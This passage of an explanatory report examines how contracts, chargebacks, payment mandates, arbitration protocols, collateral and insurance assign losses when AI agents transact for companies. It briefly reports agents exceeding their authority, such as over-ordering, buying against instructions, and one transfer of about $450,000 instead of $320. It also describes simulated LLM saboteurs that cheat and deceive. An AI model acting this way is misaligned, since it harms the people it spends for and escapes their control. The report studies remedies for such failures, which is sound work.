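The terms are meant for a framework contract between two companies or for the rules of an online platform. The companies agree which automated systems they may use and promise to set them up in line with the contract. They also agree not to challenge a deal just because no person supervised it. Each company bears the legal effects of its own system's actions, with a possible exception for an "unexpected outcome".

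#### Errors

The draft gives three definitions of an unexpected outcome. Suppose the framework contract allows orders of up to 200 units, the manufacturer limits its agent to 100, and the agent orders 150.

- **Outside the contract's limits.** The order is not unexpected, because the contract allows up to 200 units.
- **Outside the parties' reasonable expectations.** The answer depends on the kind of system and what the contract allows it to do.
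- **Outside the user's own settings.** The order is unexpected, because it exceeds the manufacturer's limit of 100.

The third definition is risky for the supplier, which may have no way to see the manufacturer's settings. The companies then choose what happens after an unexpected outcome:

| Option | Must the manufacturer give notice? | Does the order bind it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes, promptly | Yes, unless both companies agree otherwise |
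| C | Yes, promptly | No, but it can choose to accept the order |
| D | Yes, promptly | No, but a late notice makes the order binding |

Option B applies when the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the action, and it does not use the definitions above. The supplier must agree to release the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has only a right to ask.

The other options, A, C and D, protect the manufacturer more than article 8 of the UN model law does, because only article 8 requires that the supplier knew or should have known that the order was unexpected. Under the other options, a supplier could buy steel for an order that looked normal and then learn that the order does not bind the manufacturer. Option C also lets the manufacturer keep the order if prices have risen and reject it if they have fallen. The duty to give prompt notice limits this advantage, but the draft does not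 define "prompt" or specify the effect of late notice under option C.

If the contract lists the permitted systems by name, a routine update to a newer AI model could also disqualify an agent. Depending on the option the companies chose, the agent's orders would then fall outside the terms, put the manufacturer in breach, or bind the manufacturer and make it liable for the supplier's losses.

#### Suspension and reversal

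The draft has no terms for suspending performance while the two sides review an unexpected action, or for reversing performance. Suppose the agent places the order for 150 units on Monday, the lorry leaves on Tuesday and the manufacturer sends its notice on Wednesday. Under option D, the order does not bind the manufacturer if the notice was prompt. But the draft does not settle who pays for the return journey, when the manufacturer gets its money back or what happens to the haulier's contract.

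The answers to these questions would depend on general law, which varies between countries. The companies could instead add their own terms. For example, the terms could let either company pause delivery and payment for 24 hours after a notice, and could make the company whose system caused the error pay for the return. These terms would bind only the companies that agreed to them, so they would not require the haulier to give up its fee or the machine builder to return the parts.

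### A void contract and a completed transfer

Declaring a contract void does not change the entries on a ledger. Suppose the manufacturer pays the supplier 900 from an escrow program, and a court later finds that the sale was invalid. The ledger still shows that the supplier owns the money. The court can order the supplier to send it back, but the supplier has to sign a new transfer to do so.

Quoine could change the entries in its customers' accounts but had no legal right to do so. The manufacturer has a legal right to its 900 but cannot change the ledger, so the court order may be worthless if the supplier has disappeared or spent the money, or if nobody knows who controls its address.

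A buyer can also still legally owe the price after an escrow refund. If the evaluator in an ERC-8183 job does not respond, the manufacturer can get its 900 back and keep the parts. But UNCITRAL's guide points out that code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. If the companies agreed to a sale at 900 and the manufacturer accepted the parts, the refund does not normally cancel its debt, and the supplier can sue for the price. To win, the supplier would have to identify the company behind the manufacturer's address and prove both the agreement and the delivery, so it should keep records of all three outside the escrow program.

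## Payment reversals, arbitration, collateral and insurance

A lawsuit over 900 can easily cost more than the amount in dispute, so in small deals a wronged company more often relies on a payment reversal, an arbitrator or a deposit that the other side forfeits.

### How a card chargeback works

Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays the supplier 900 by card and no parts arrive. The card network's rules let the manufacturer's bank take the money back without the supplier's consent:

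1. The manufacturer tells the bank that issued its card why it disputes the charge, for example because nobody authorized it or the goods never came. It usually has about 120 days to do so.
2. If the complaint fits the network's rules, the issuing bank sends a chargeback to the supplier's bank and usually credits the manufacturer provisionally.
3. The supplier's bank takes the 900 from the supplier's account, often with a fee.
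4. The supplier accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as a signed delivery note, typically within a few weeks.
5. If the evidence convinces the issuing bank, it reverses the credit. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides, and the losing side pays a further fee.

This works because the supplier agreed to the rules in order to accept cards. The result settles only who holds the money, so either company can still sue under the contract. If the manufacturer received the parts and lied, a supplier without proof of delivery loses both the parts and the 900.

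Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that when a cardholder denies authorizing a payment, the merchant can bear the loss unless it can prove proper authorization. Authorization is harder to prove when an AI agent made the payment. The law firm expects merchants without an accepted form of proof to use their existing fraud controls to block agents.

Bank transfers offer the manufacturer much less protection. Once the 900 is in the supplier's account, the manufacturer's bank can ask for it back, but the supplier usually has to agree. Payments in stablecoins such as USDC are similar, because only the supplier can sign a refund. Some issuers can freeze tokens, for example after a court order, but freezing them does not return the manufacturer's money. A supplier worried about false chargebacks may prefer these methods because they are hard to reverse.

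### What an AP2 mandate proves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to supply the missing proof of authorization. Google developed it and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. In the current version, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies, an agent can buy without a person present. For the order of parts, it would work like this:

1. On a screen that no language model controls, an employee of the manufacturer signs two "open" mandates. They allow the agent to buy 90 units of the part and to pay up to 900. Both name the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
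2. The supplier signs a checkout record with the items and the price, and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates that contain the hash of this record. The checkout mandate covers the purchase and the payment mandate covers the money.
4. The supplier's software checks the purchase against the employee's limits, and the company that provides the payment credentials checks the payment.
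5. The companies that accept or reject the mandates return signed receipts.

In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the mandates and receipts refer to the same checkout. If they do, these records are evidence of what the employee approved and what each company saw. AP2 does not cover the rest of the dispute, including how long companies must keep the records.

An agent must not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. This rule prevents the agent from using one permission for several purchases, but a seller that never replies can leave it waiting, as in Eberhardt and Habiba's airline example.

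### Who pays for an authorized mistake

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that lets an agent spend up to $5,000 on a holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each payment was within the limit, and each merchant delivered what the agent ordered. A signed mandate would prove this, but it would not show that the agent had understood what the family wanted.

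Wagman lists five parties that might bear the loss: the family that gave an unclear instruction, the company whose model misread it, a merchant whose own agent negotiated worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider. No rule currently determines which of them bears it.

Sometimes the records do not show whether the agent had permission. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent orders one through the user's account, where a permission granted weeks earlier still allows purchases. The AI company has a record of the instruction, the shop has one of the order and the payment service has one of the charge, but nothing links the three records. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require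 such agents to keep real-time records, but would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

By late 2026, the main groups had taken different positions:

- **Merchants.** Retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). The payment company PayPal expects AP2 mandates to strengthen merchants' position in disputes.
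- **Banks.** At a November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, panelists discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.
- **Consumer protection.** The same article reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman would also require agents to serve their users' interests and disclose payments from merchants.

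Wagman suggests assigning the losses to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made the party that had not adopted them pay for certain kinds of fraud. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the protocols will agree on such a rule, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

Until there is a rule, many disputes may depend on platforms' standard terms. FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* points out that platforms write these terms alone and usually reserve the right to change them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, limits the problem by having the user approve each purchase.

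### Legal terms that an agent can find and prove

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman argue that market forces alone are unlikely to fill these gaps. If companies do not build legal infrastructure for agents, courts will apply doctrines designed for people, with costly and unpredictable results, according to the summary of their paper in the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*

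Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) discusses how a company can become bound, through ratification, to a deal that its agent had no authority to make, and how one software error can recur in thousands of deals and lead to class actions. As an example of ratification, a manufacturer that authorized its agent to buy only 90 units but knowingly keeps 120 may have to pay for all of them.

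New infrastructure is easier to justify for evidence and procedure than for contract validity, because US law has recognized contracts between electronic agents since 1999. Hoffman himself observes that courts have usually adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time. The AAA sells arbitration services, so it has a financial interest in whether new infrastructure is needed.

In June 2026, the AAA and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, with Google, IBM and others as founding contributors. As the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes, it ties the exact terms of a deal to the payment:

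1. The supplier publishes a file at a standard address on its website. The file links to the supplier's terms, gives their hash and can name a dispute procedure. In one example from the Legal Context Protocol specification, a seller names the AAA's commercial arbitration rules and New York.
2. The manufacturer's agent downloads the terms and checks them against the hash.
3. The agent compares the terms with its principal's policy, which might rule out sellers that offer no dispute procedure.
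4. The agent pays, the hash goes on record with the payment, and both companies keep a copy of the terms.

An arbitrator can later recompute the hash from either copy, so the companies cannot credibly argue about which text applied. But the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* says that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable, nor does it address model mistakes or an agent's lack of authority. If the terms said that the order lapses when no haulier confirms, the hash would prove that they included this condition, but someone would still have to make the supplier return the 900.

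IETF's *ADRP* (2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, proposes adding an arbitration mandate to AP2. The mandate sets the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees, and the principal signs it when deploying the agent. The agent can raise an alarm, but only the principal can file a binding dispute. The escrow then releases, refunds or splits the money according to the arbitrator's decision.

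These arrangements have hardly any track record. None of the published accounts of AP2, the Legal Context Protocol or the arbitration draft cited here reports a decided dispute. The AAA has an AI arbitrator, but in February 2026 it handled only construction disputes that could be decided on documents, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026). The closest court decision is still *Quoine*, which concerned much simpler software.

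### When breach does not pay

A remedy can also prevent breaches if it makes them unprofitable. Suppose the haulier has received its 60 in advance and considers not sending a lorry. Let *g* be what it gains by breaching instead of performing, *d* the chance that someone detects the breach and makes it pay, and *P* the amount it then pays. Its expected profit from the breach is *g* − *dP*, so breach does not pay when

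*g* < *dP*, or equivalently *P* > *g*/*d*

If the gain is 60 and the detection chance is 0.8, the penalty must exceed 60/0.8 = 75. The penalty includes any refund, so a haulier that must return its fee of 60 must pay more than 15 on top of that.

If the manufacturer collects the penalty in only three out of four detected cases, *d* falls to 0.6 and the penalty must exceed 100. If *d* is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 600. A US court might refuse to enforce that as unreasonably large, and the haulier may not have the money.

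High penalties also hurt honest companies when imposed by mistake. If an honest haulier has a 5% chance of wrongly losing 75 on each job, its average loss is 3.75 per job, which it will add to its price or avoid by declining the work.

#### Penalties and mediation in a simulated market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested several remedies in a simulated market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds, and Ng and Shen gradually added 16 saboteurs that always cheated.

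| What agents could use besides messages | Total benefit per honest agent |
|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |

The market with contracts did slightly worse than the one with only messages. Agents breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due (21.3%). They also made far fewer trades (2,717, compared with 12,563 with only messages), partly because each contract took several steps and many agents refused to sign.

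The deterrence condition may explain why the penalty was too weak for some trades. Each unit of a needed good was worth 3, so even with certain detection, a penalty of 6 would not stop an agent from keeping three units worth 9. The saboteurs would have ignored any penalty. Filing a complaint was also unattractive, because a victim paid 1 to file and received 3 if it won, a net gain of 2 after losing at least one unit worth 3.

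The mediator succeeded because neither side could cheat once both had handed it a trade. It also charged no fee. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple saboteurs with AI agents that spread rumors and made bait offers, the strongest attack reduced the benefit by only 13.3%.

However, the mediator was part of the simulation's software, which controlled everyone's goods, and no mediator has that power over a real supplier's warehouse. Ng and Shen also ran each condition only once, so the small difference between using contracts and using only messages may be due to chance.

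### Collateral and underwriting

Collateral is an asset that a company deposits in advance and loses if it fails to meet its obligations, so nobody has to collect a penalty afterwards. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines collateral with insurance for jobs in which an agent needs the client's money before anyone can check its work. The agent's fee stays in escrow until the work is checked, as in an ERC-8183 job, but escrow cannot protect money that the agent has to spend before then.

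Suppose the manufacturer again gives an exchange agent 900 to convert into another currency:

1. The exchange agent asks an underwriter, a company that takes on risk for a price, to cover the 900.
2. The underwriter estimates the chance of failure and sets a premium and a deposit.
3. The manufacturer pays the premium, and the exchange agent locks the deposit.
4. The manufacturer or the underwriter approves the release of the 900. If an AI agent represents the manufacturer, that agent must approve it too.
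5. The exchange agent does the work and submits evidence, such as a bank receipt, to an evaluator.
6. If the evaluator finds a failure that the policy covers, the manufacturer files a claim. The deposit pays part of it and the underwriter pays the rest, up to an agreed limit.

If the underwriter refuses cover or the exchange agent refuses to lock a deposit, a person at the manufacturer can still go ahead at the company's own risk.

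The premium is the underwriter's expected loss plus a markup. If the chance of failure is 15% and the deposit is 450, the underwriter expects to pay 0.15 × (900 − 450) = 67.50. With a 20% markup, the premium is 81.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no markup on premiums, clients bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter went bankrupt. A 10% markup kept it solvent. At a 100% markup, clients covered only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. These loss reductions do not subtract the premiums clients paid, so they overstate the benefit.

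Requiring deposits also prevented 12% to 23% of failures in these tests, because some providers refused to pay them and the jobs never started. But an underwriter that failed to recognize risky jobs charged too little and lost heavily.

The simulation does not model deliberate theft, because each job fails with a fixed probability. By the deterrence condition, a deposit of 450 does not stop an exchange agent from disappearing with 900, even if detection is certain. The manufacturer would get its money back, and the underwriter would lose 450. The simulation also assumes that jobs fail independently, but a faulty update to a widely used AI model could cause thousands of failures at once. An underwriter would need much larger reserves to survive that.

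### Insurance claims that software can check

A company may recover little under its AI provider's standard terms when the provider's agent causes a loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. The paper, by a different team from *Quantifying Trust*, proposes that providers back specific promises with money on a ledger.

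A provider might promise that its email agent will write only to listed addresses, with a payout of 0.1 ether per violation and a reserve of 1 ether. A claim then proceeds as follows:

1. While the agent works, the provider's software records each tool call. It sends the user a signed hash of the record so far and regularly puts hashes on the ledger.
2. A user who notices a violation files a claim with a bond, a small deposit that discourages unfounded claims.
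3. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or if the record does not match the hashes, the user wins.
4. Otherwise, the verifier runs a program that checks the record against the promise.
5. If the program finds a violation, the user gets the payout and the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond.

The provider therefore cannot win by staying silent, as a client in an ERC-8183 job can when it is also the evaluator. If the verifier does not respond, the user can recover the bond after ten days and file again.

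The team tested the checks on recorded runs from three benchmarks. The checks found a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after the team made two of the benchmarks record more information, such as the user's consent. The checks also raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without violations.

Detection rates varied widely around the averages. Where attackers tricked agents into actions such as sending money or data to the wrong place, the checks caught more than 90% of violations. In customer-service tasks with one model, they caught only 16.3%, or 62.6% with better records. For a breach that gains 60, the deterrence condition would require a penalty above 368 at the lower rate and above 96 at the higher one. The payment system worked technically in a test of 16 claims on the Base ledger, but these were trials, not disputes between companies.

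The scheme leaves several kinds of loss uncovered:

- **Losses above the payout.** The payout is fixed in advance. In one real incident, an agent sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 when he had asked for about $320. A check on payment size could have flagged the transfer, but a payout of 0.1 ether would hardly have helped.
- **Many failures at once.** A reserve of 1 ether pays ten claims. If one error affected a thousand users, the other 990 would have to wait for someone to add money. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and claim the reserve before real users did.
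- **Questions of judgment.** The program can check whether an agent emailed a forbidden address, but not whether it chose a suitable hotel.
- **Events outside the record.** If the provider promised that the manufacturer's agent would order at most 90 units and the agent ordered 120, the record would show it. If the haulier accepted a booking and never sent a lorry, the agent's record would show only a successful booking.
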